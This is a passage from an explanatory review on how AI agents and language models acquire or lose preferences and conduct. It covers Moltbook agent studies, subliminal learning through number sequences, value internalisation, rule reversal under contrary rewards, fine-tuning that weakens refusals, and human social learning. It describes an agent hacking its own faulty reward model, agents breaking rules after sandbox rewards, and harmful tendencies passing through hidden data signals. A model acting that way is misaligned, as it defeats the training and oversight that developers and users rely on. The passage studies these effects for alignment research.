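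net progress = change in distance from low-scoring posts − change in distance from high-scoring posts

If the distance from the low-scoring posts grows from 0.20 to 0.25, and the distance from the high-scoring posts shrinks from 0.20 to 0.15, net progress is 0.05 − (−0.05), or 0.10. An agent that learned from votes should have positive net progress. The observed values centred on zero and looked almost the same after the researchers randomly shuffled the scores among the posts. The result was similar when they compared sequences of words instead of meanings.

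Li and colleagues also found that after an agent commented on another agent's post, the commenter's next 20 posts were no closer in meaning to that post than its previous 20 had been. Over time, agents were as likely to move away from the average content of the site as towards it.

The test of votes includes only agents with at least 20 posts, while the average author in the data wrote seven or eight. It therefore covers mainly the busiest agents, whose content also changed least over time, and provides little evidence about the many agents that posted only occasionally.

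In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents from 27 January to 28 February. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its highest-scoring one. This share was about 60 per cent for the most popular agents and about 35 per cent for agents of middling popularity. The researchers treat anything above 50 per cent as a sign that the reward increased posting, and conclude that agents respond strongly to social rewards.

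The benchmark should be somewhat lower than 50 per cent. If votes had no effect, an agent's best post would be equally likely to fall anywhere in its history, so on average (n − 1) / 2n of its n posts would come after the best one. That is 33 per cent for three posts and 45 per cent for ten. The 35 per cent for less popular agents is therefore close to what we would expect if votes had no effect. The 60 per cent for popular agents is higher than chance predicts, but it would also appear if their early posts attracted more attention than their later ones.

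Many agents have a persona, a short description of their character and interests. Feng and colleagues' other main result is that agents' posts tended to become less similar to their personas after their highest-scoring post. Among 9,214 agents with a persona and enough posts, the average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and similarity fell for 71 per cent of these agents.

Time could explain some of this fall, since the same study found that agents drifted from their personas during their first week in any case. A flood of automated posts could explain more. About 57 per cent of all posts were machine-readable commands for creating and trading a digital token, and 356,000 of them appeared on 9 February alone. Feng and colleagues do not mention excluding these posts from the drift test. A token command might, for example, have a similarity of 0.05 to a typical persona. If 30 per cent of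 an agent's later posts were such commands and the rest stayed at 0.345, the average would fall to 0.256, enough to account for the whole drift. Li and colleagues used data that ended the day before the flood, and removed any post repeated more than 1,000 times.

The two teams' conclusions about feedback conflict, although their measurements do not directly do so. Li and colleagues measured only whether an agent moved towards the subject of its successful post. An agent could post more after a success, and drift from its persona, without making that move. Li and colleagues' test is the stronger one because it compares the real scores with shuffled ones. Feng and colleagues showed that behaviour changed after a high score, but not that the score caused the change.

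### Memory and human involvement on Moltbook

An agent can adapt to votes on its posts only if it receives information about them. Neither study reports that votes were used to train the underlying models, so any effect would have to come through the context, for example through saved notes that the agent reads before it writes. Li and colleagues report that agents on Moltbook have individual memory, unlike those in three earlier agent societies, but they do not describe what that memory contained. If an agent's notes left out the scores of its earlier posts, we would expect the zero effect that Li and colleagues found. Their result shows that feedback did not steer content under Moltbook's conditions, but agents with a full record of their scores might behave differently.

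Shared memory was also weak. Li and colleagues published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received recommendations of real accounts or posts.

Influence was easier to see within a single thread, where the agent probably had the earlier messages in its context. Feng and colleagues found that 3.6 per cent of comments were hostile under ordinary posts and 13.7 per cent under hostile ones. Some subjects may provoke hostility in both posts and comments, so copying may not explain the whole difference.

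People influenced some of the activity on Moltbook, although both teams describe it as a site where only agents take part. Feng and colleagues cite Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which used the timing of posts to separate autonomous from human-influenced activity and concluded that people had initiated many of the site's viral phenomena. A person can initiate a post by writing it or by instructing an agent to write it, so we can't infer from this finding how many posts people wrote themselves.

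Human involvement is a particular problem for a study built around each agent's most successful post. If an owner prompted that post and then left the agent alone, or gave it new instructions afterwards, the agent's behaviour would change even if it did not respond to votes. Neither of the two large studies separated agents that people were steering from those acting on their own.

### Learning a preference from numbers

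In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher praises flawed business plans, we expect a student trained on that praise to do the same. More surprisingly, a student can acquire a preference from data that seems unrelated to it.

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Their paper, *Language Models Transmit Behavioural Traits Through Hidden Signals in Data*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026. In the basic experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as owls, and asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about owls, and asked it to name its favourite animal. It named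 owls more often than a control student trained in the same way on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction. The researchers also found that preferences could transfer through computer code and written reasoning, and that a tendency towards harmful behaviour could spread in the same way.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to politicians and actors. Each student trained on 10,000 answers. The control version of Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06 per cent of its answers, while the version trained on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78 per cent. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, though generally less strongly than numbers.

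The effect varied widely between models and preferences. It was weaker in Google's Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in the French model Ministral 8B. Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Fine-tuning on the animal data also disrupted Qwen's answers more generally, and only about half still named a single animal as requested.

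Filtering out suspicious numbers would be difficult. For one animal, the panda, van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the biased teacher's sequences from ordinary ones. Given one of each, it would pick out the biased teacher's sequence 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A more powerful classifier might do better.

### Why the starting model matters

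Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student starting with the same weights. Fine-tuning the student to match the teacher's outputs moves its weights partly in the same direction as the change that made the teacher biased, even if the outputs are unrelated to that bias.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows why. Both weights start at zero. The model's tendency to write a certain number is a + b, and its preference for owls is a. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its a to 1, which also raises its number tendency to 1. The student starts with the same two zeros and trains only to match the teacher's number tendency. Because a and b contribute equally to that tendency, training raises both to 0.5. The student's preference for owls is now 0.5, although its training data contained nothing about owls.

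In a student built differently, the tendency to produce the number might depend on weights c and d, and the preference for owls on weight e. Training on the same number would raise c and d but leave e at zero. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting points, as this explanation predicts. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that for preferences to transfer, teacher and student need the same internal links between preferences and numbers, which separately initialised networks are unlikely to develop.

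*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar limit on the transfer of a skill. The researchers trained a Qwen3.6 model to count letters with 97.6 per cent accuracy, then had it answer unrelated requests. A second copy of Qwen3.6 became better at counting letters after training on those answers, but remained far less accurate than the first model, its teacher. A Nemotron model trained on the teacher's answers reached 9.5 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent for its control. Direct training on letter counting raised Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9 per cent, so it was capable of learning the skill.

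Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this condition more thoroughly and found that it is not absolute. They used small base models, mostly Pythia models with 160 million weights, so they could vary the initial weights and the order of the pretraining text separately. They trained thousands of students on teachers' numbers under many settings, and measured the share of students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did. By chance, this share would rarely exceed about 4 per cent.

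| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and text order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting point therefore makes transfer through numbers much stronger, but some transfer can occur without it. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so the gains may be smaller in practice. An earlier experiment with fewer runs could easily have missed effects of this size.

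Transfer between different models is easier when the data carries more information. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer can occur when the teacher answers questions on a broad range of subjects. Tang and colleagues also tried a form of distillation in which the student writes ordinary text and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The signal is less hidden in this method, because the teacher's probabilities include one for the word "bear" even when the text never mentions bears. When the researchers left animal names out of the calculation, transfer fell sharply.

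The feature of the numbers that transmits the preference also seems to differ between models. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across its answers removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, which suggests that the order of the numbers matters. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched the originals only in how often each number came first in an answer. Students still acquired 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo.

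### Is the effect an artefact of the training method?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common shortcut in fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the model's original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones, whose number is controlled by a setting called rank. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. Transfer weakened when the rank was much lower or higher, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the original weights instead.

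Tang and colleagues' results contradict the claim that subliminal learning requires LoRA, because they obtained transfer in Pythia-160M while training all of its weights. Their model was far smaller than Qwen2.5-7B and had never gone through assistant training, so both results may be correct for the models tested. Whether the effect is common in large assistants trained without LoRA remains open. Cloud and colleagues' most consistent results came from OpenAI's models, which they fine-tuned through a service whose method OpenAI has not published.

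### Which changes outlast the conversation?

A preference that a model picks up solely from other agents' messages lasts only while those messages, or notes about them, remain in its context. The agents in Ashery and colleagues' populations kept to their convention because each agent's prompt included a record of its recent interactions.

A preference acquired through training carries over to new conversations, but it may show only in some of them. Nief and colleagues showed this by varying the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. They trained Qwen on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with Qwen's standard system prompt in every example. At rank 32, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers under the same prompt, compared with a baseline of 8.9 per cent. With an empty system prompt, the figure was 12.9 per cent.

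The preference could depend even more strongly on the prompt. A student trained at rank 8, with a prompt identifying it as ChatGPT in every example, mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers under that prompt and in 0.9 per cent under Qwen's standard prompt. A developer who tested this student only with the standard prompt would conclude that it had no preference for wolves.

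## When does a learned preference last after the approval stops?

If training stops when the raters' feedback does, an assistant will keep answering as the raters taught it. The learned preference can fade if training continues with a different reward. Suppose raters have rewarded an assistant for pointing out flaws in business plans, and later training rewards only short conversations. Pointing out a flaw takes extra turns, so replies that do it now receive less reward than average, and each update makes them less likely.

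When approval stops, a learned behaviour does not necessarily disappear, because updates depend on differences between rewards. A learner loses a behaviour when it brings a penalty or when an alternative earns more reward. A behaviour has been internalised when it once depended on outside approval but now continues without it, as when a child keeps sharing toys with no adult in the room.

### An internal substitute for the caregiver

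Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, simulated a learner whose caregiver leaves halfway through. The agent moved around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green square. It had 20 steps in each episode and could turn on the spot or move forward, with a penalty of 0.045 for each forward move. The caregiver gave a reward of 0.4 when the agent reached the green square, and the environment gave none.

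If we ignore the small discount on later rewards, a route with four forward moves earned 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 while the caregiver was present. The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes. The same route then earned −0.18, and turning on the spot earned zero. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent soon stopped reaching the square.

The researchers gave another agent a second network that learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the current state and action. It trained on the rewards the agent had received so far. The agent's total reward was

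R = movement cost + P × caregiver's reward + (1 − P) × predicted reward

where P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. After the caregiver left, this agent reached the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

The second network resembles the reward model that developers train on human judgments. But an assistant does not normally use that reward model after deployment, whereas the simulated agent keeps its second network and continues to learn from it.

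A separate reward network can also help in unfamiliar surroundings, because it scores one action at a time, while the policy must choose a whole sequence correctly. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents in grids with one obstacle, removed the caregiver, and let the agents learn for another 6,000 episodes in grids with five obstacles. They then scored the agents by the caregiver's standard on 100 new episodes. Agents that learned from their internal reward did better than copies whose weights were frozen when the caregiver left. They did not differ significantly from agents that received the caregiver's real rewards in the new grids, but with only ten runs, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

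The method also worked when the reward depended on someone else's success. In this version, a boulder blocked another player's path to the green square, and the caregiver rewarded the agent when that player arrived. After the caregiver left, the agent with the internal reward kept helping in new grids, while the agent without it stopped moving the boulder.

### When the internal reward is wrong

An internal reward preserves whatever the reward network has learned, including its errors. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the network on a twelfth of the usual data and then removed the caregiver. The agent's internal reward rose, but the agent reached the green square less and less often. It had learned to hack its own reward model by moving in loops that the faulty network scored highly, a form of reward hacking.

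In the simulations, each doubling of the number of observed rewards cut the network's prediction error about tenfold. If that relationship holds over the whole range, observing a twelfth as many rewards would make the error almost 4,000 times as large. The researchers suggest that a learner is ready for independence when the improvement further feedback would bring to its internal reward is smaller than the burden on the caregiver of providing it.

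More data would not remove every error, because approval can be ambiguous. A caregiver might reward the agent for moving the boulder, since the agent has then done its part. Unless the agent could infer what the caregiver meant, it would learn to value moving boulders, whether or not this helped anyone.

In the simulations, only a small penalty for moving discouraged the agent from reaching the square after the caregiver had left. A reward for some other behaviour could still have changed what the agent did if it had been larger than the internal reward.

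### Approval as a running count

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses an environment that later rewards the opposite behaviour. The agent chooses between a task action, which completes its assignment, and a conduct action, which follows a rule. For example, an assistant may be assigned to get the owner of the flawed business plan to apply for a loan. Praising the plan achieves this, but a rule requires the assistant to mention the flaw. People who judge the conversations reward the assistant only for following the rule, while a sandbox, an automated training environment, rewards it only for completed applications.

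In the model, the agent chooses the task action with probability

P(task) = (α + k) / (α + β + n)

where n is the number of times it has met the situation and k is the number of those times that the environment rewarded the task action. The numbers α and β represent the initial bias. They work like imagined earlier experience, with α exposures in favour of the task and β in favour of good conduct. Statisticians call this a Beta prior.

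With a uniform prior, α and β are both 1, and the agent starts with a violation probability of 1/2. Ten exposures that reward good conduct reduce it to 1/12, and ten sandbox exposures then raise it back to 11/22, or 1/2. Brennan and colleagues call this point reversal, because at least half of the agent's choices now break the rule. In general, the number of contrary exposures needed for reversal is about the number of good exposures plus β minus α. An agent with an α of 4 and a β of 1 starts with a violation probability of 0.8. Ten good exposures reduce it to 0.27, and seven contrary ones are then enough for reversal.

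The formula makes the agent choose each action about as often as the environment rewards it. If the environment rewards the task 80 per cent of the time, this agent is right only 68 per cent of the time, while one that always chooses the task is right 80 per cent. Brennan and colleagues justify this matching by selection among copies. In their model, all copies of an agent face the same outcome, and only those that chose the rewarded action leave successors. If every copy chooses the task, the population dies out the first time the environment rewards good conduct. In the long run, the population grows fastest when 80 per cent of the copies choose the task.

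### Reversal and the first violation

An agent can break the rule long before its behaviour reverses. After ten good exposures, the probability of a violation is 1/12 at the first sandbox exposure, 2/13 at the second, 3/14 at the third and 4/15 at the fourth. The probability that the agent has not yet broken the rule falls to 0.92, 0.78, 0.61 and 0.45, so by the fourth exposure it has more likely than not done so. Brennan and colleagues give these figures for a uniform prior, with an evaluator checking one decision at each exposure:

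| Memory | Good exposures first | Contrary exposures to reversal | First violation likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every exposure | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Keeps every exposure | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Keeps every exposure | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Forgets 10% at each step | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Forgets 10% at each step | Unlimited | 7 | 5 |

With full memory, having 100 times as many good exposures delays reversal a hundredfold but delays the first violation less than tenfold, because the time to a first violation grows roughly with the square root of the number of good exposures. After 100 good exposures, the agent will probably break the rule by the twelfth contrary one, even though its probability of a violation at that exposure is still only about 0.11. Running many copies shortens the wait further. If 100 copies act at each contrary exposure, an evaluator who checks all of them will probably see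 a violation by the fourth, even after 1,000 good exposures.

The early violations depend on the assumption that only copies that chose the rewarded action leave successors. If other copies can leave successors too, the best policy may be to follow the rule without exception until the task is rewarded often enough to pass a threshold. In that case, the number of contrary exposures before the first violation grows in proportion to the number of good exposures.

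The last two rows of the table describe an agent that moves its estimated probability of a violation a tenth of the way towards each new outcome. Even if unlimited good experience has brought this estimate to zero, seven contrary exposures raise it to 1 − 0.9⁷, or 0.52. More good experience beforehand cannot delay reversal beyond those seven exposures, because the agent keeps no record of how much it had.

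Forgetting helps when people's judgments change, because an agent that weights all its experience equally adapts slowly. A long memory preserves bad habits as well as good ones. For example, an agent that starts with 100 sandbox exposures has a violation probability of 0.99 and needs 100 good exposures to bring that probability back to 1/2.

### Learned conduct or a fixed rule?

Developers could instead fix the importance of the task and the rule in advance. Brennan and colleagues tested a policy that gives each a constant weight and chooses the task with probability

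P(task) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2.18 × T − 2.98 × C))

T measures how much is at stake in the task, and C measures how much is at stake in the rule. The weights are those that best fit the simulated environment, in which people never reward a violation when C is 2 or more. At a C of 2.5, raising T from 1 to 4 still increases the probability of a violation from 0.5 to 78 per cent, so a valuable enough task can make a violation likely. The counting rule avoids this problem because it depends on how often people reward an action, not on how much is at stake.

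A prohibition sets the probability of an action to zero, and later training cannot change that. It also prevents the agent from learning that the rule was a mistake. The table compares a prohibition with three kinds of learner over 139 exposures, the average number for each situation in the researchers' main simulation. In the last column, people reward the forbidden action 5 per cent of the time, and a deployment of 100 copies ends if no copy takes that action when people reward it.

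| Starting point | Expected violations if the rule is right | Contrary exposures to reversal, after 100 good ones | Chance of survival if the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 4.52 | 100 | 92% |
| Strong bias towards the rule (β = 10,000) | 0.014 | 10,099 | 0.1% |
| 99% certain that the rule has no exceptions | 0.010 | 100 | 4% |
| Prohibition | 0 | Never | 0.1% |

The agent that is 99 per cent certain the rule has no exceptions almost never breaks it while people reward only good conduct. But a single reward for breaking the rule proves that exceptions exist, and from then on the agent behaves like the one with the uniform prior. The strong bias lasts much longer under contrary training, but is nearly as dangerous as a prohibition if the developers were wrong about the rule.

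Brennan and colleagues recommend a prohibition where developers can be sure the rule has no exceptions, and learning where they cannot. If developers are unsure and one violation could end the deployment, no design is certain to survive. The researchers acknowledge that the choice between two actions leaves out options such as asking for clarification or deferring to a person. Either could avoid both a violation and a wrong refusal.

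A model may still disobey a written instruction, so the instruction is not a prohibition in this sense. Training can make a forbidden reply extremely unlikely but can't rule it out, because the softmax gives every token some probability. Software outside the model can sometimes prevent an action, for example by denying an assistant access to the tool that submits loan applications.

### Tests with small neural networks

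A neural network doesn't keep an explicit count for each situation, so Brennan and colleagues tested whether small networks would behave like their formulas. The networks received the stakes T and C as inputs and output the probability of choosing the task. The researchers trained some networks to predict which action the environment had rewarded, and others with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that makes a network's own rewarded actions more likely. They trained both kinds with and without replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier training into later updates.

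Each network went through every situation about 139 times in an environment that represented human judgment, then about 21 times in a sandbox that always rewarded the task. The table shows violation rates in situations where the first environment had never rewarded the task. The researchers measured the rates in the last column before the sandbox phase, using task stakes twice as high as any in training.

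| Network learned to | Replay | Violations during the sandbox phase | Violations at unfamiliar high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the rewarded action | None | Over 97% within 4 exposures | 8% |
| Predict the rewarded action | Full | 12% after 21 exposures | 9% |
| Repeat its own rewarded actions | None | 100% after 10 exposures | 83% |
| Repeat its own rewarded actions | Full | 0% after 21 exposures | 69% |

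The networks without replay lost the conduct almost at once, like the forgetful learner. With full replay, the predicting network came close to the 13 per cent that the counting formula gives. The REINFORCE network with full replay was unaffected by the sandbox, probably because its stored examples still favoured good conduct by a wide margin. But it usually broke the rule when the stakes were higher than any it had encountered. So conduct that survives contrary training may still fail in a new situation.

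When the researchers reversed the order of the environments, replay preserved the bad habit. The predicting network with full replay had been exposed to each situation only about 14 times in the sandbox, yet it still broke the rule about 10 per cent of the time after 20,000 rounds of human judgment. The version without replay fell below that rate within about 30 rounds.

Brennan and colleagues warn that their results don't establish how deployed language models behave, because their networks are tiny and learned from judgments generated by a formula. They propose a similar experiment on an open-weight language model, varying the amount of good experience, the use of replay and the order of the two environments. The experiment would also test whether a stronger KL penalty towards the well-behaved model slows the loss of the learned preference.

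### Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals

The counting model keeps separate counts for each situation, so it predicts that practice in mathematics should not affect how a language model responds to a harmful request. Existing experiments on language models contradict this prediction. In a language model, both behaviours depend on the same weights.

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests paired with refusals. After they fine-tuned it on 5,000 school mathematics problems, it gave unsafe answers to 66 per cent of harmful requests. The figure was 46.4 per cent when they used programming tasks instead, and only 6.2 per cent when they trained the model to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The amount of damage therefore depends on the new task, even when no example rewards bad conduct.

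Other work supports this finding. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that mathematics training substantially weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful examples did. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites earlier studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples could be enough to weaken refusals. It argues that such training disrupts the mechanism that directs harmful requests to a refusal, and that developers can recover the lost behaviour. If this is right, a model that has stopped refusing may still contain much of what it learned. The counting model cannot represent this, because it describes each situation with a single probability.

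Replay also helped language models, without requiring the whole training history. Alssum and colleagues mixed 250 stored safety examples into the mathematics training, together with the scores that the safe model had originally given to each token. After this training, only 0.5 per cent of the model's answers to harmful requests were unsafe. Its accuracy in mathematics was 22.0 per cent, compared with 24.8 per cent without replay. A method that stored no examples but penalised changes to the weights most important for safety was much less effective, with 44.8 per cent of answers unsafe.

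The researchers also replaced a tenth of the mathematics examples with harmful ones, which makes the experiment more like Brennan and colleagues' sandbox. After ordinary fine-tuning, 76.7 per cent of answers were unsafe. Replay reduced this to 2.3 per cent, or 3.5 per cent with only 50 stored examples. But the model with 250 stored examples refused 14.4 per cent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 1.3 per cent without replay. These models are small and had a single short round of safety training, so the percentages may not apply to commercial assistants.

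### Does more training make conduct last longer?

In Brennan and colleagues' model, more good experience always leaves the agent better behaved after any given number of contrary exposures, even for the learner that forgets. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite pattern in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B, which were fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour and then on up to 2,000 examples of bad behaviour. One experiment used safe and unsafe answers, and the other used positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more good examples behaved better at first, but their scores fell faster during the contrary training and ended up lower.

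Ji and colleagues call this "rebound" and attribute it to the amount of text used in pretraining. They treat a language model as a system that compresses all its training data together, and derive that training on a little new data worsens the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much text as the training on good behaviour, the fit to the good examples would worsen about 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining text. Their tests on other models were consistent with a role for pretraining. The initial fall was faster in larger Qwen models, with up to 7 billion weights, and in copies of TinyLlama that had seen more pretraining text.

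The inverse relationship helps explain why fine-tuned conduct is fragile, but it does not obviously explain rebound, because it implies that conduct learned from more good examples should be harder to dislodge. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a further part of the explanation, in which more training on good conduct moves a model further from its pretrained state and so strengthens the pull back towards it.

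If pretraining has such a strong pull, developers might do better to shape behavior earlier, as Tice and colleagues did with text about well-behaved AI. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites Ji and colleagues' work in arguing for teaching values through synthetic documents.

Extensive reinforcement learning may make behaviour more durable than training on a few thousand examples does. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compares a model trained by reinforcement learning on beneficial traits with the same model before that training. The researchers fine-tuned both to give bad health advice. On three broader tests of alignment, the score of the model without the earlier training fell by an average of 0.36, and the other model's score fell by 0.26 less. On health questions, the advantage was only 0.07. The earlier training did little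 to protect the behaviour that the fine-tuning directly opposed, and mainly kept the damage from spreading. The researchers acknowledge that large amounts of reinforcement learning might entrench some behaviours whether or not the reward targets beneficial traits.

This result shows that a model with more training in good conduct will not always lose more of it. It does not refute rebound, because the experiments used different models, training methods and tests.

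Preferences in the same model can also differ in how long they last. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) examines models given preferences for cheese and for American options through character training, which is fine-tuning meant to give a model particular traits. After further reinforcement learning on harmless prompts, with no reward against either preference, the models still showed the preference for cheese 90.0 to 99.7 per cent of the time, but the preference for American options only 18.8 to 89.0 per cent of the time. After ordinary reinforcement learning on programming tasks, models trained on rules that were simply assigned showed the preference for American options 59.5 per cent of the time, compared with 77.0 per cent for models whose rules were grounded in values.

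## How does this compare with human socialisation?

Socialisation is the lasting adaptation of an agent's behaviour to the norms and responses of those it lives or interacts with. Examples include a child learning to say thank you and a new employee learning from colleagues how blunt to be with clients. Like an AI assistant in training, both receive approval and correction and see how others behave. But people and machines can learn in different ways and still behave alike, so each resemblance needs its own evidence.

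### Does agreeing with others act as a reward?

Neuroscientists often describe reward learning with a rule like this:

expected reward ← expected reward + α × (reward − expected reward)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error, and α is the learning rate. If a speaker expects a joke to get 4 laughs and it gets 9, the prediction error is 5, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises the expectation to 4.5. The prediction error plays much the same role as the advantage in a policy-gradient update, which compares a reply's reward with a baseline.

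Klucharev, Hytönen and colleagues (2009), in *Reinforcement learning signal predicts social conformity*, looked for a reinforcement learning signal in people who disagreed with a group. Participants in a brain scanner rated the attractiveness of women's faces and then saw what were supposedly other people's average ratings. When they rated the same faces again, their ratings had moved towards the group's. According to *The neuroscience of social conformity*, when a participant differed from the group, activity rose in the rostral cingulate zone, which helps to process conflict, and fell in the nucleus accumbens, which is associated with the expectation of reward. The size of these signals predicted whether the participant would later conform.

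The pattern looks like a negative prediction error, as if disagreement were a smaller reward than expected. Mauter and Liljeholm (2026) object in *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity* that the ventral striatum, the region that contains the nucleus accumbens, also responds to novelty, unpleasant events and even imitating simple movements. Activity there therefore does not prove that agreement is rewarding.

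In one behavioural study, 359 people played a gambling game in groups of three. In each round, every player chose one of two abstract shapes, then saw what both shapes paid and what the other two players had chosen. Both shapes also changed colour, depending on whether the player had won and how many others had made the same choice. The colour had no effect on the payoffs.

If agreement is a reward, a colour that regularly appears with it should become more attractive. Suppose agreeing with one other player is worth as much as 10 cents. A losing choice that both others also made would then be worth 20 cents instead of nothing, and the player should learn to associate some of that value with the colour. If players only copied each other's choices, we would not expect this effect.

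The players conformed. In the first study, they were more likely to stay with a losing shape if both others had chosen it than if neither had, although the visible payoffs gave them no reason to think the others were better informed. Yet they showed no preference for the colours that had accompanied agreement. In both studies, the copying rule also fitted their choices better than the social-reward rule, and combining the two did not improve the fit.

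These results count against the view that agreement works just like money. They are less informative about approval, because nobody in the game praised or criticised anyone. The test could also have missed a weak effect of agreement, since even money had only a small effect on how much players liked the colours, and no consistent effect among players who gave their winnings to charity. Najar and colleagues found that another player's choices affect later choices much as a reward would. Their finding is compatible with either result, because they did not test whether the effect spreads to irrelevant surroundings.

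### Likes on social media

People on social media receive explicit approval and can decide when to seek more. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on Instagram and on three discussion sites about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They compared each user to an animal in a box with a single lever. The animal presses sooner when rewards are frequent, because it then misses more reward by waiting.

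Their model balances the cost of waiting against the effort of posting. Suppose, as a simplification, that waiting t days before the next post costs R × t missed likes, where R is the average number of likes per day. Suppose also that posting in quick succession takes an effort worth C / t likes. The total cost is lowest when

t = √(C / R)

If C is 40 and R is 10, the user should post every two days. If R rises to 40, the user should post every day.

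On Instagram, the time between posts was about 18 per cent, or about 8 hours, shorter when the model estimated that a user's reward rate was high than when it was low. The reductions on the other sites were 8, 16 and 18 per cent. For about 70 per cent of Instagram users, the learning model described the timing of posts better than a fixed posting rate did. The researchers also identified four groups of people who learned differently, one of which hardly responded to likes.

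These data alone cannot show that likes caused the faster posting. Someone on holiday, for example, might post more photographs and also get more likes for them. The researchers therefore invited 176 people to post memes whenever they wanted during a 25-minute session. Each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, supposedly from other participants. People waited about 11 per cent longer between posts in the half with fewer likes. Approval therefore had a causal effect on when people posted, though the effect was modest and the session was short. The study did not measure whether approval changed what they said.

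*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) used software to detect moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. Users who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again. Two experiments with 240 participants in total supported this result. Users also adjusted to how much outrage was usual in their network. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was common, feedback on their own posts mattered less, apparently because people who can see what is normal depend less on being rewarded for it.

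Reward training similarly makes an assistant's approved responses more frequent. Li and colleagues found no such effect of votes on the content of AI agents' posts on Moltbook, perhaps because the agents' notes did not record the votes. Lindström and colleagues studied how long people wait before posting, a decision an assistant normally doesn't make because it answers when a user writes. Approval can therefore change what an assistant says, but not how long it waits.

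### What do people mean by praise and punishment?

A learner that tries to collect as much praise as possible can fail to learn what the praise was meant to teach. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked people to train virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. Each dog started in the bottom left corner and had to reach a house in the top right corner by walking up the left side and along the top, avoiding the garden that covered the other four tiles.

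Suppose the trainer gives 1 point for each correct step and takes away 1 for each wrong one. Walking straight to the house earns 4 points and ends the exercise. The dog could instead go up, up and right along the path, then return to its starting point through the garden by going down, down and left. Only the two steps down are wrong, since the last step leaves the garden. The loop therefore earns 4 − 2 = 2 points. After three loops the dog has 6 points, so a dog that maximises points has reason never to enter the house.

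A learner that treats the points as a message would have no reason to repeat the loop. Suppose it thinks the trainer is equally likely to want it to reach the house or only to stay on the path. It takes a step backwards along the path, and the trainer scolds it. If trainers scold 90 per cent of wrong steps and 10 per cent of correct ones, this scolding is nine times as likely if the trainer wants it to reach the house, so the learner should now be 90 per cent confident that this is the aim.

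In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on 24 separate steps, each by a different dog. They could choose anything from a mild shock to a few treats. Thirty-six gave feedback that would make at least one loop worthwhile for a reward-maximising dog. The researchers counted a loop between two path tiles if both steps earned positive feedback. For the longer loops through the garden, they relied on each participant's own view of what dogs prefer. The six-step loop earned an average of 1.20 points, where a single step could earn at most 1. Replacing the scale with purely physical or purely verbal feedback made no clear difference.

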